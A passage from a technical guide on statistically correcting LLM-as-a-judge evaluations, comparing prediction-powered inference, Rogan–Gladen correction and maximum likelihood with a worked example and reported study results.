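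The effective sample size of 166 in the running example is an estimate, because the correlation of 0.66 comes from 100 answers. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.51 to 0.81, which gives an effective sample size between about 130 and 250. Reports should give a range with any effective sample size estimated from a small sample.

### The control variate behind the formula

The tuned estimate uses a control variate. The experts' average on the sample is the noisy quantity of interest, and the grader's pass rate on the same answers is the control. The grader's pass rate on the whole pool gives the control's expected value. Here the control came out one point below that value, so the analyst raises the experts' average by λ points.

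In a textbook control variate, the analyst knows the control's true average exactly, and the best weight is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), the slope of the line that best predicts Y from f. In the example, that slope is 0.68. Here the evaluator has to estimate the grader's true pass rate from a pool of N answers, and the noise in that estimate divides the best weight by 1 + n/N. A pool of 900 answers lowers the weight from 0.68 to 0.61, while a pool of 100,000 would barely change it.

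Some analysts average the model grades over all 1,000 answers, including the 100 that experts graded, and then subtract the mean error. In the example this gives 64.9% − 4% = 60.9%. This is a standard estimator for missing data, and *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues) points out that it is the same as choosing λ = 1/(1 + n/N), here 0.9. Its margin is 8.0 points, which is narrower than at full weight but wider than at the optimal λ.

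### Recalibrating the grader, and the limit on precision

There is a simpler way to see what the tuned weight does with pass-or-fail grades. In the sample, experts passed 54 of the 64 answers that the grader passed (84.4%) and 6 of the 36 that it failed (16.7%). So the evaluator can treat every pass from the grader as 0.844 of a pass and every fail as 0.167 of one. Over all 1,000 answers the grader gave 649 passes and 351 fails, and the average of the translated grades is

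0.649 × 84.4% + 0.351 × 16.7% = 60.6%

This is exactly the tuned PPI estimate. The optimal weight of 0.61 is the difference between the two percentages (67.7 points) multiplied by 0.9, the pool's share of all the answers.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the agreement is general. They also show that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator using the same pass-or-fail grades can have a smaller variance, a minimum called the *efficiency bound*. An evaluator who has reached this bound can only make the estimate more precise with more expert grades or a more informative grader. Asking the same grader for the probability that an answer is correct, instead of a verdict, might provide more information, since a pass alone does not show how confident the grader is.

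*PPI++* gives a stricter version of the bound for an evaluator who can use the whole answer, not just a grade. For an average, tuned PPI reaches that bound if the grader's score increases linearly with the expected expert grade for each answer, but no real grader meets this condition.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two AI models. For each of three pairs of models, they kept a random 10% of the votes and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, tuned PPI's 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage and averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 points at full weight. But 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 votes per pair, and the ordinary formula applied to those votes alone gives intervals at most 23 to 26 points wide. Using the model graders therefore apparently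 made the estimates less precise in this test. Their verdicts were often only a little better than chance, and the samples were too small to rely much on the large-sample guarantee.

**Graders that give scores.** With more than two possible grades, a single weight may no longer be enough, because it counts each extra point from the grader as the same number of expert points. In the most extreme case simulated by Chen and colleagues, a grader sorts answers into levels 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and experts give these answers an average of 1, 2 and 9 points on a longer scale, with a variance of 1 around each average. The variance of the expert scores is 13.7. With a very large pool, full-weight PPI reduces this to 9, and the best single weight reduces it to 3. Replacing each level with the experts' average score for it reduces the variance to 1, which makes the interval 42% narrower than with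 the best single weight. In the simulation, all of these corrected estimates had about the right coverage and differed only in width.

This replacement is called *recalibration*. In their paper on power analysis, Chen and colleagues point out that PPI stays unbiased if the evaluator first applies any fixed function to the model grades, as long as the sample and the pool get the same function. The best function replaces each model grade with the average expert grade for that model grade. If the grader has only a few levels, the evaluator can estimate this function with one average per level, as in the example. For a continuous score, the evaluator can fit a smooth curve or use a method called RePPI, which estimates the function with a machine-learning model.

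*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) uses a cruder version that needs fewer expert grades. The method is for graders that avoid extreme scores. If people mostly give one star or five, such a grader may score the bad answers a point too high and the good ones a point too low. These errors cancel in the overall mean error, so a single correction would remove neither. The method divides the answers into bands by the grader's score, runs PPI separately in each band, and averages the results, weighting each band by its share of the pool.

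They compared the methods on human ratings of AI-written summaries and of two question-answering systems, using 300 human grades each time. The table gives each interval's width as a percentage of the width from human grades alone.

| Method | Summaries: supported by the source | Summaries: main idea | Question answering, system 1 | Question answering, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI, full weight | 87.3% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 85.5% |
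| PPI, one tuned weight | 84.8% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| Five bands, one tuned weight each | 82.6% | 91.6% | 76.4% | 68.8% |

The bands helped most on the question-answering data and very little on the summaries, where a single tuned weight already gave nearly all the improvement possible from the grader. Hofer and colleagues also tried choosing the bands with a regression tree, an algorithm that searches for the most useful places to cut. With five bands, the intervals were slightly narrower still and had good coverage. When they also used the data to choose the number of bands, coverage fell to between 86% and 92%, below the intended 95%, because 300 grades were too few for the tree to find real patterns without also fitting chance ones.

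### A Bayesian version

The formulas so far rely on the normal approximation, and each new design needs its own derivation. Hofer and colleagues use simulation instead. They give each unknown rate a probability distribution that reflects the data, draw from all the distributions many times, and calculate the pass rate from each draw.

The running example has three unknown rates: the grader's pass rate (585 of 900 in the pool), the experts' pass rate among answers the grader passed (54 of 64), and their pass rate among answers it failed (6 of 36). One draw might give 66%, 81% and 20%, for an overall pass rate of 0.66 × 81% + 0.34 × 20%, or about 60%. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 draws. It runs from about 53% to 68%, the same as the tuned PPI interval to the nearest percentage point.

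Hofer and colleagues also found that the Bayesian form of ordinary PPI gave practically the same intervals as the classical formula, so an evaluator with a simple pass rate and a decent sample has little reason to switch. The Bayesian form's advantage is flexibility. If the grader sometimes answers "unknown", the evaluator adds a third group with its own expert pass rate and draws values for that rate as well. The same approach covers comparisons in which both experts and grader may declare a tie. Combining rates in this way also keeps the interval between 0% and 100%, whereas an interval based on the normal distribution can extend outside that range.

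### When the grader learns from the expert grades

The proof that PPI is unbiased assumes the grader was fixed before the expert grades were collected. Evaluators often break this assumption by fine-tuning a grader on the expert grades, putting some of them into its prompt as examples, or trying ten prompts and keeping the one that agrees best with the experts. The grader then does better on the expert-graded sample than on new answers, so the measured error is too small.

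In the worst case, a grader memorises the 100 expert grades. Its error on the sample is then zero, so PPI subtracts nothing. In the running example, PPI would report the pool average of 65% with a margin of 3.1 points. If the grader is still 4 points too lenient on new answers, the true rate is 61%, which falls outside the interval. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions only make PPI less precise, but it is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for inference.

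The simple remedy is to split the expert grades. An evaluator might use 20 of the 100 to develop the grader, then freeze it and correct its average with the other 80. If the grader ends up as good as the one in the example, the margin is 8.3 points instead of 7.5. That increase is reasonable when a person writes the prompt, because 20 answers are often enough to notice that a grader misapplies the criteria. Training a model on expert grades takes many more, and none of those could be used for the correction.

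*Cross-fitting* avoids most of this loss. With 100 expert grades, it works as follows.

1. Divide the 100 answers at random into five groups of 20.
2. Train five graders, each on the 80 answers outside one of the groups.
3. Have each grader grade the 20 answers that it has not seen, and all 900 answers in the pool.
4. Average the pool grades over the five graders, and subtract the mean error over the 100 answers, each graded by the one grader that had not seen it.

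Each group of 20 gives an unbiased estimate of its own grader's error, so the earlier proof applies to each of the five parts and to their average. This method uses all 100 expert grades for both training and correction. But the five graders share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated and the simple variance formula is only approximate.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) compared its version of cross-fitting with splitting off part of the labelled data for training. Cross-fitting consistently detected real effects more often with the same number of labels. Its intervals also varied less between runs, so the conclusion depended less on how the answers were divided into groups.

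Cross-fitting suits graders that a computer can retrain automatically. A person writing prompts by hand would have to write five, each without using what they learned from one of the groups, which is hard to do once they have read that group for the other prompts. A separate development set is safer for a hand-written prompt.

The evaluator also learns the tuning weight and the recalibration curve from the expert grades. Estimating a single weight from 100 grades does little harm, but a flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the sample, as the regression tree did when it chose its own number of bands. The evaluator can cross-fit the curve in the same way, estimating it on four groups and applying it to the fifth, without running the model grader again.

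## Correcting through the model grader's error rates

PPI corrects for the grader's mean error, in which wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel. An older family of methods estimates how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, then uses those rates to infer the true pass rate from the grader's pass rate. These methods usually give wider intervals than PPI, but they can work even when the share of good answers in the expert-graded sample differs from the share in the pool.

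### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. In the running example, the grader passed 54 of the 60 answers that experts passed, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It failed 30 of the 40 that experts failed, so its specificity is 0.75.

Suppose that experts would pass a share θ of all answers. The grader's passes are then the good answers it rightly passes plus the bad ones it wrongly passes, and its pass rate g is

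g = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

With θ = 0.6 this gives 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64, the grader's pass rate in the sample. The evaluator can measure g on the pool and both error rates on the sample, so θ is the only unknown. Solving for it gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests:

θ = (g + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the running example the grader passed 65% of the pool, so the estimate is (0.65 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or 61.5%.

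The denominator is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often, which leaves the formula undefined. Estimates can also fall outside the possible range. A grader with a specificity of 0.75 should pass at least 25% of any large pool, because it passes a quarter of even the bad answers. If it passed only 20%, the formula would give −7.7%, which software usually reports as zero.

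### Why the interval is so wide

The estimate depends on three measured rates, each with its own sampling error. Raising g by one point raises the estimate by 1/J points. Raising the specificity by one point raises it by (1 − θ)/J, and raising the sensitivity by one point lowers it by θ/J. The three rates come from different answers, so their errors are independent. The analyst can square each of these effects, multiply it by the variance of the rate, and add up the results:

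variance = [g(1 − g)/N + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n_bad + θ² Se(1 − Se)/n_good] / J²

Here n_good and n_bad are the numbers of answers that experts passed and failed, 60 and 40. In the example this gives

(0.00025 + 0.00069 + 0.00057)/0.65² = 0.00358

The standard error is 6.0 points and the 95% margin is 11.7 points, compared with a margin of 9.6 points for the 100 expert grades alone. Adding 900 model grades has made the estimate less precise, about as precise as one from 67 expert grades alone. Even with unlimited model grades, the margin would be 10.7 points, still wider than with the 100 expert grades alone.

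Dividing by J amplifies the noise. If the true pass rate rises by one point, this grader's pass rate rises by only 0.65 points, because it fails some of the new good answers and would have passed some of the bad ones they replace. To recover the true change, the evaluator must multiply the observed change by 1/0.65, or 1.54, which multiplies the noise by the same factor. With J = 0.2, the factor would be 5.

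Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this relates to PPI. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the tuned PPI formula with a weight of 1/J on the model grades. In the example,

60% + 1.54 × (65% − 64%) = 61.5%

The Rogan–Gladen weight of 1.54 is more than twice the best weight of 0.61, which is why the interval is wider than with the experts alone. In general, the best weight is the Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/J, multiplied by ρ² and by N/(n + N). Both factors are below 1 for an imperfect grader, so Rogan–Gladen always gives such a grader more weight than is best for precision.

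### Fitting the pass rate and the error rates together

Rogan–Gladen treats the sensitivity and specificity measured in the sample as exact. A *maximum-likelihood* estimate instead treats them as unknown, along with θ, and uses the values of θ, Se and Sp that make the observed data most probable. The data are the four cells of the table and the 585 passes and 315 fails in the pool.

The values that best fit the sample are a pass rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. With these values, the grader should pass 64% of the pool, but it passed 65%. Rogan–Gladen accounts for the difference by raising only the pass rate, to 61.5%. Maximum likelihood adjusts all three values, because the error rates estimated from the sample could easily be off by a few points. It gives a pass rate of 60.6%, a sensitivity of 0.903 and a specificity of 0.743. Tuned PPI also gave a pass rate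 of 60.6%. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood and tuned PPI are equally precise in large samples when grades are pass-or-fail.

If the evaluator knew for certain that the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, the margin in the running example would be 4.3 points instead of 7.5. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this difference the "oracle gap" in *Noisy but Valid*. In their simulations with 100 human grades and 10,000 model grades, every practical method, including PPI, did worse than one given the true error rates.

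Some of the gap might be recoverable if the evaluator can rule out implausible error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, fit the same likelihood but keep each error rate within bounds. Each rate's bounds are the range that contains it with 75% probability, given the expert grades and a uniform prior. In the running example, the bounds would be about 84% to 93% for sensitivity and 66% to 81% for specificity. The unbounded estimates already fall within these ranges, so the estimated pass rate would still be 60.6%. The bounds would change the estimate only if the grader passed less than about 54% or more than about 74% of the pool. Changes in the error rates could then no longer explain all of the disagreement between pool and sample, so the estimated pass rate would have to move further to explain the rest.

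Shen and colleagues tested this on two real datasets, estimating a classifier's error rate on toxic comments and the share of unsafe answers from a chatbot. The bounds cut the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI, with the largest cuts when there were few expert grades. Adding roughly ten expert grades per hundred would also cut the error by 9%. The reduction reached about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the grader's confidence and gave each group its own error rates and bounds.

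Bounds that are too tight add bias, and more data does not remove it. Suppose an evaluator fixes the sensitivity at 0.95, perhaps based on an earlier study, when it is really 0.90. In the running example, the estimate is then about 3.5 points too low on average, which is enough to cancel the gain in precision. Taking the bounds from the sample reduces this risk but uses the same expert grades twice, once to set the bounds and again in the likelihood. Shen and colleagues report that this reuse works well in their experiments, though their theory does not cover it.

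### How the methods compare

When the expert-graded sample and the pool come from the same source, the evidence favors PPI over Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance for every grader that is imperfect but better than chance, even when PPI gives full weight to the model grades.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Worth this many expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
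| Experts alone | 60.0% | 9.6 points | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 61.5% | 11.7 points | 67 |
| PPI, full weight | 61.0% | 8.4 points | 131 |
| Tuned PPI or maximum likelihood | 60.6% | 7.5 points | 166 |

Chen and colleagues also simulated 2,000 answers at a time, with 20, 100 or 200 expert grades on average and graders whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. All the corrected estimates had roughly the right coverage, though Rogan–Gladen's intervals often contained the truth more than the intended 90% of the time because they were so wide. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, they were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's. With only 20 expert grades, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, since dividing by a noisy J shifts the average result. (In the running example this bias is only about 0.2 points.)

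The simulated graders were fairly weak, but the real ones in the same paper were often weaker. In the test on Chatbot Arena votes, J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale, compared with 27 to 30 for tuned PPI and maximum likelihood.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue for the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, with six older models and GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. Their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, with coverage of 95% to 99%. Their grader was probably more accurate on these models, whose quality differed more, and they may have had more human votes. The method is therefore usable on real data when the grader is accurate enough.

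With an unlimited pool of model-graded answers, Rogan–Gladen beats the same number of expert grades used alone if the squared correlation between model grades and expert grades is above one half. If the model grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854. At 0.90, Rogan–Gladen beats expert grades alone when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 when it is between 6% and 94%. In the running example the squared correlation is 0.44, so Rogan–Gladen does worse than the expert grades alone. At exactly one half, Rogan–Gladen only breaks even, while tuned PPI with an unlimited pool would make 100 expert grades worth 200.

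**Choosing how many good and bad answers to grade.** Lee and colleagues narrow the interval by controlling the mix of answers in the expert-graded sample. Their procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten good and ten bad answers, which gives rough error rates. It then sets the ratio of bad to good answers to

(1/g − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 expert grades, this gave shorter intervals than grading 100 answers of each kind.

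Much of that gain disappears in comparison with a random sample, which already has close to the best proportions of good and bad answers. In the running example, the formula gives 54 good answers and 46 bad ones, where a random sample would have 60 and 40, and this reduces the margin only from 11.7 points to 11.6. If the true pass rate were 90%, the margin would be 12.2 points with equal numbers, 10.4 with the formula and 10.2 with a random sample. The evaluator also cannot choose good and bad answers before an expert has graded them. The procedure therefore suits evaluators who already have answers of known quality, such as proofs in which an expert has planted errors, provided the grader has the same error rates on these as on ordinary answers.

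### When the share of good answers changes

Lee and colleagues' more important argument concerns samples that do not match the pool. Evaluators often collect expert grades once and reuse them for months while the model improves, or choose difficult answers to study the grader's mistakes. The sample then contains a different share of good answers than the pool does.

Suppose the 100 expert-graded answers in the running example came from an older version of the model and the 900 in the pool came from a newer one. Experts would pass 80% of the new answers, but nobody knows this yet. The grader still passes 90% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, so it passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77% of the pool, or 693 answers.

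| Method | Estimate of the new pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average on the old answers | 60.0% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| Tuned PPI | 67.9% | 60.5% to 75.3% |
| PPI, full weight | 73.0% | 64.7% to 81.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80.0% | 68.9% to 91.1% |

PPI fails because the grader's mean error depends on the mix of answers. The grader fails 10% of good answers and passes 25% of bad ones. It therefore overstated the pass rate by 4 points on the old answers, which were 60% good, but understates it by 3 points on the new ones, which are 80% good. PPI subtracts 4 points when it should add 3, so its estimate is 7 points too low. Its interval includes the true 80% only because 100 expert grades leave a wide margin. With 1,000, the interval would exclude 80%.

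For a weight λ, the size of the bias is

(1 − λJ) × (share of good answers in the sample − share in the pool)

With full weight the bias is 0.35 × (−20) = −7 points, and with the tuned weight of 0.61 it is −12 points. Tuning increases the bias because it pulls the estimate towards the experts' average on the old answers. The bias disappears only at λ = 1/J, the weight that Rogan–Gladen uses, so an evaluator who wants to avoid it when the share changes has to accept the extra noise.

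Lee and colleagues simulated this situation with a grader that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They held the true pass rate in the pool at 50% and varied the rate in the expert-graded sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but the PPI estimate and the one that recalibrates the grader were biased whenever the two rates differed. By the formula above, full-weight PPI would be off by 10 percentage points at either extreme.

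The method works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets of answers, which the pool alone cannot show. In the example, the grader passed 64% of the old answers and 77% of the new ones. If the model improved and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is right. But the same pass rates would result if the new model were no better but wrote more persuasive wrong answers, so that the grader passed 57.5% of bad answers instead of 25%. The true pass rate would then still be 60%, and Rogan–Gladen would be 20 points too high, full-weight PPI 13 points and tuned PPI 8 points.

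Fiedler found a grader whose error rates differed substantially between two models. The test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, so the true pass rates were available. Graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large passed 99% of the good answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler then corrected Gemma's score with the error rates measured on Qwen. This moved the estimate from 69.9% to 24.4%, while Gemma's true score was 76.6%.

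Measuring the error rates on Gemma's own answers did not fix the method, because J for Gemma was only 0.09. The Rogan–Gladen interval from about 240 graded answers ran from 0% to 100%, while tuned PPI gave 75.5% to 85.5% from the same number of answers. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval, and comparing J between models before using one model's error rates for another. The comparison can miss a problem, as it did on mathematics questions, where the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen was small enough to be due to chance, but using Qwen's error rates put the estimate for Gemma 7 points too low.

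### Which method to use

If experts grade a random sample of the answers being evaluated, the evaluator should use tuned PPI or, for pass-or-fail grades, maximum likelihood. Rogan–Gladen has no statistical advantage here. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are still useful to report, because they show whether the grader is too lenient, too strict or both, which can help the evaluator fix the grader's instructions or choose another grader. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of statistical power compared with PPI for this reason. Bounds on the error rates may help when there are only a few dozen expert grades, but the gains reported so far are modest and come mainly from experiments by the team that proposed the bounds.

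If the expert grades come from an earlier model or another set of answers, the best solution is usually to collect some new ones. In the example of the improved model, Rogan–Gladen used 100 old expert grades and had a margin of 11.1 points. About 50 expert grades on randomly chosen new answers would give the same margin without any model grader, and about 32 would be enough with tuned PPI. At 36 minutes per grade, those 32 would take about 19 hours, and the result would not depend on the grader's error rates having stayed the same. (The normal approximation is rough with so few grades, so 40 or 50 would be safer.)

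Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when new expert grades are impossible or too slow to get, for example when an evaluator monitors a deployed model daily and its share of good answers varies. The grader should have a high J, ideally above 0.7 or so, and the answers should be of the same kind as those used to measure the grader's error rates. Even then, experts should occasionally grade a few dozen recent answers, since the evaluator couldn't otherwise tell a change in the grader's error rates from a change in the model.

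## How much a model grader can save

With tuned PPI, the running example's 100 expert grades give as precise an estimate as 166 would without a model grader. An evaluator planning a study starts from the widest interval they can accept and calculates how many answers to send to experts. That number depends mainly on ρ², the squared correlation between the model grades and the expert grades.

### Why the saving cannot exceed ρ²

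If model grades cost nothing and the pool of answers is unlimited, the evaluator can know the grader's pass rate exactly, say 64%. But experts sometimes disagree with the grader. In the running example, they passed 84.4% of the answers that the grader passed and 16.7% of those that it failed. Expert verdicts therefore vary within each group, and only more expert grades can reduce the uncertainty from that variation.

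The variance of expert grades is 0.844 × 0.156 = 0.132 among the grader's passes and 0.167 × 0.833 = 0.139 among its fails. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is 0.134. Over all answers the variance is 0.24, so the grader accounts for 44% of it, which is ρ², and leaves 56%. The number of grades needed for a given margin is proportional to the variance, so the experts need to grade only 56% as many answers. If n₀ is the number needed without a model grader,

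n = n₀ × (1 − ρ²)

At a 60% pass rate, a margin of error of 5 points takes 369 expert grades without this grader and 207 with it. At 36 minutes per grade, the grader saves about 97 of 221 expert hours.

Chen and colleagues point out in their power analysis that this is the efficiency bound described earlier, so a more sophisticated estimator would not help. For graders that give scores, the bound uses the correlation after recalibration.

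**A limited pool.** If there are T answers in all, including those that experts grade, the formula becomes

n = n₀ × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n₀/T)

With 1,000 answers, the evaluator needs 247 expert grades instead of 207. If there were only 369 answers, the evaluator would need 369 expert grades, because experts would have to grade every answer. These numbers are for estimating the pass rate on the wider class of tasks. Estimating the pass rate on just the 1,000 answers takes 270 expert grades without the model grader and 172 with it.

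The table gives the number of expert grades needed for a margin of 5 points at a 60% pass rate. The last column shows how often a model grader that also passes 60% of answers must agree with the experts to reach each ρ².

| ρ² | Expert grades, unlimited pool | Expert grades, 1,000 answers in all | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 369 | 369 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 332 | 345 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 296 | 319 | 73% |
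| 0.3 | 259 | 291 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 222 | 260 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 185 | 227 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 148 | 190 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 111 | 150 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 74 | 105 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 37 | 56 | 98% |

A model grader that agrees with experts on 73% of answers saves only a fifth of the experts' grading work, and less if the pool is small. Most of the possible saving comes from the last few percentage points of agreement, which are also the hardest to get.

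**Planning with an uncertain ρ².** The evaluator usually estimates ρ² from a pilot study. In the running example, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.51 to 0.81, so ρ² could be from 0.26 to 0.66. With 1,000 answers in all, a margin of 5 points would then take between 168 and 302 expert grades. A cautious evaluator would plan for about 300. If the evaluator planned for 247 and ρ² turned out to be 0.26, the margin would only widen from 5 points to 5.5, and the interval would still have about the right coverage.

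### Which errors matter

PPI removes a grader's constant bias, so only errors that vary between answers limit the saving. The running example's grader disagrees with the experts on 16% of answers, so its mean squared error is 0.16, which has three parts. The constant bias of 4 points contributes 0.04², or 0.0016, which PPI removes by subtracting the mean error. Another 0.024 arises because full-weight PPI counts a pass from the grader as worth 100 points more than a fail, when the experts' pass rates for the two groups differ by only 68 points. Tuning the weight removes this part. The remaining 0.134, or 84% of the total, can't be predicted from the grader's grade, and only expert grades can reduce its effect.

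Two other graders each grade 100 answers, of which the experts pass 60, and each agrees with the experts on 80. One, which is very strict, passes 40 answers, all of them good, and fails 20 good ones, so its bias is −20 points. The other passes 60 answers, 10 of them bad, and fails 10 good ones, so its bias is zero. The strict grader has the higher ρ², 0.44 against 0.34, though an evaluator who compared pass rates would prefer the unbiased one. With unlimited model grades, a margin of 5 points would take 205 expert grades with the strict grader and 244 with the unbiased one.

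Experts learn nothing new by checking an answer the strict grader passes, because that answer is certainly good, whereas the unbiased grader's verdicts are never certain. An evaluator choosing between two grader prompts should therefore compare their correlations with the expert grades and ignore the difference in average leniency.

### Converting agreement, kappa and F1 to ρ²

Papers on model graders rarely report ρ². They usually report agreement, kappa or F1. If they also give the pass rates, the conversion for pass-or-fail grades is simple. With p for the experts' pass rate and g for the grader's,

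ρ = (share that both pass − p × g) / √(p(1 − p) × g(1 − g))

If a paper reports agreement but not the share that both the expert and the grader pass, that share is (agreement + p + g − 1)/2. In the running example this is (0.84 + 0.60 + 0.64 − 1)/2 = 0.54, so ρ is 0.66 and ρ² is 0.44. The 84% agreement is almost twice ρ², so it overstates how useful the grader is.

Agreement alone does not determine ρ². If a grader agrees with experts on 90% of answers and passes the same share as they do, ρ² is 0.64 when half of the answers are good and 0.20 when 90% are good. In the second case, a grader that passed everything would also reach 90% agreement, but it would save no expert grades.

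**Kappa** is easier to use. If the grader and the experts pass the same share of answers, kappa equals ρ. Otherwise it is slightly smaller, so squaring it gives a lower limit for ρ². On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. When the pass rates match, ρ² is then about 0.37 to 0.64, so a grader at the bottom of that range saves little more than a third of the expert grades.

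**Macro-F1** is the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails. When the grader and the experts have equal pass rates, ρ is exactly 2 × macro-F1 − 1. When their pass rates differ, the formula again gives a lower limit, so a macro-F1 of 0.75 means a ρ² of at least 0.25. This doesn't work with an F1 score for passes alone, which ignores the answers that both the grader and the experts fail.

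**Sensitivity and specificity** give ρ² as soon as the evaluator has a guess at the pass rate. Rearranging the formulas of Chen and colleagues gives

ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / (g(1 − g))

where J is Youden's J and g, the grader's pass rate, follows from the same three numbers.

For continuous scores, some papers report an R² calculated from the mean squared error. This R² is at most ρ² because it penalizes bias and wrong scaling in the predictor, so an evaluator who plans with it will collect somewhat more expert grades than necessary.

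### The limit from expert disagreement

Even a perfect model grader could not eliminate the need for expert grades if the experts disagree among themselves. A grader that predicted exactly what share of experts would pass each answer still could not always predict the verdict of the particular expert who graded it. If r is the correlation between two experts' grades of the same answers, the largest possible ρ² between any grader's scores and a single expert's grades is r.

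Chaganty and colleagues measured this noise among paid online workers who rated summaries of news articles. Half of the variance in the overall quality ratings came from disagreement between workers, so a perfect automatic score could have saved at most 50% of the ratings. When workers instead corrected each summary and the grade was the number of corrections, the limit rose to 74%. Correcting a summary cost $0.40, compared with $0.15 for rating one.

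Experts are not much more consistent. In the figures given earlier, the correlation between reviewers of the same research papers was 0.41, so even a perfect imitation of the average reviewer could save at most 41% of reviews. The professionals in *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons, which implies a correlation of 0.42 and a limit of about 42% if each comparison has a winner and neither side is favoured. Clearer grading criteria may therefore save as much expert time as a better model grader.

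### What studies have measured

The measured savings are mostly smaller than the theory allows, and the main reason is that graders correlate poorly with people on individual answers.

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues tested automatic scores as control variates on 10,000 human judgments of summaries and of answers to search questions. The scores saved 7% to 13% of the human judgments. They failed mainly on good answers. On the question-answering data, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5, often because they used different words from the reference. With perfectly consistent human judges, the same scores would have saved 30% to 41%.

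Translation metrics have improved since then, but the savings are still modest. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimated the share of human scores that a metric can replace when measuring the difference in quality between two systems. They used data from the annual WMT translation competitions, in which people score the output of many systems on the same texts. For each pair of systems, they computed the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric's score differences. The average over all pairs, called the *saving ratio*, is their estimate.

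| Competition and languages | Systems | Metrics compared | Best metric | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English–German | 14 | 31 | MetricX | 0.155 |
| 2022, English–Russian | 15 | 30 | MetricX | 0.135 |
| 2022, Chinese–English | 14 | 31 | COMET-22 | 0.093 |
| 2023, English–Chinese | 15 | 34 | CometKiwi | 0.186 |
| 2023, Japanese–English | 17 | 35 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 |

The best of 30 or more metrics saved 9% to 19% of the human scores. GEMBA-MQM, which asks a language model to grade the translation, had a ratio of 0.09 on the English–Chinese data, half that of the best metric. BLEU, an older score based on shared word sequences, never had a ratio above 0.014 on the first four datasets.

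These figures are lower than the savings would be for a single system's average score. Averaged over all metrics and system pairs, the correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for individual systems but 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between them. To check whether the ratio predicts real savings, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of the data and counted how many human scores each method needed to detect the known differences between systems. The correlation between the ratio and the number of scores saved was at least 0.86 on every dataset.

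The usual correlation, between average scores for each system, can overstate how much a model grader saves. On the English–Chinese data, CometKiwi's average scores had a correlation of 0.992 with the human averages, but its saving ratio was only 0.186. Averaging over a thousand texts removes most of the variable errors from the system scores, but those errors remain in the small sample that people score, and they determine the saving. Only a correlation across individual answers can be used for planning.

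Search engines are a more favourable case. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of the first four results of a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human annotations alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reduced it to 3.50. Reaching that precision with human annotations alone would take about 48, so the model grader saved 38% of them. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86, a saving of 25%.

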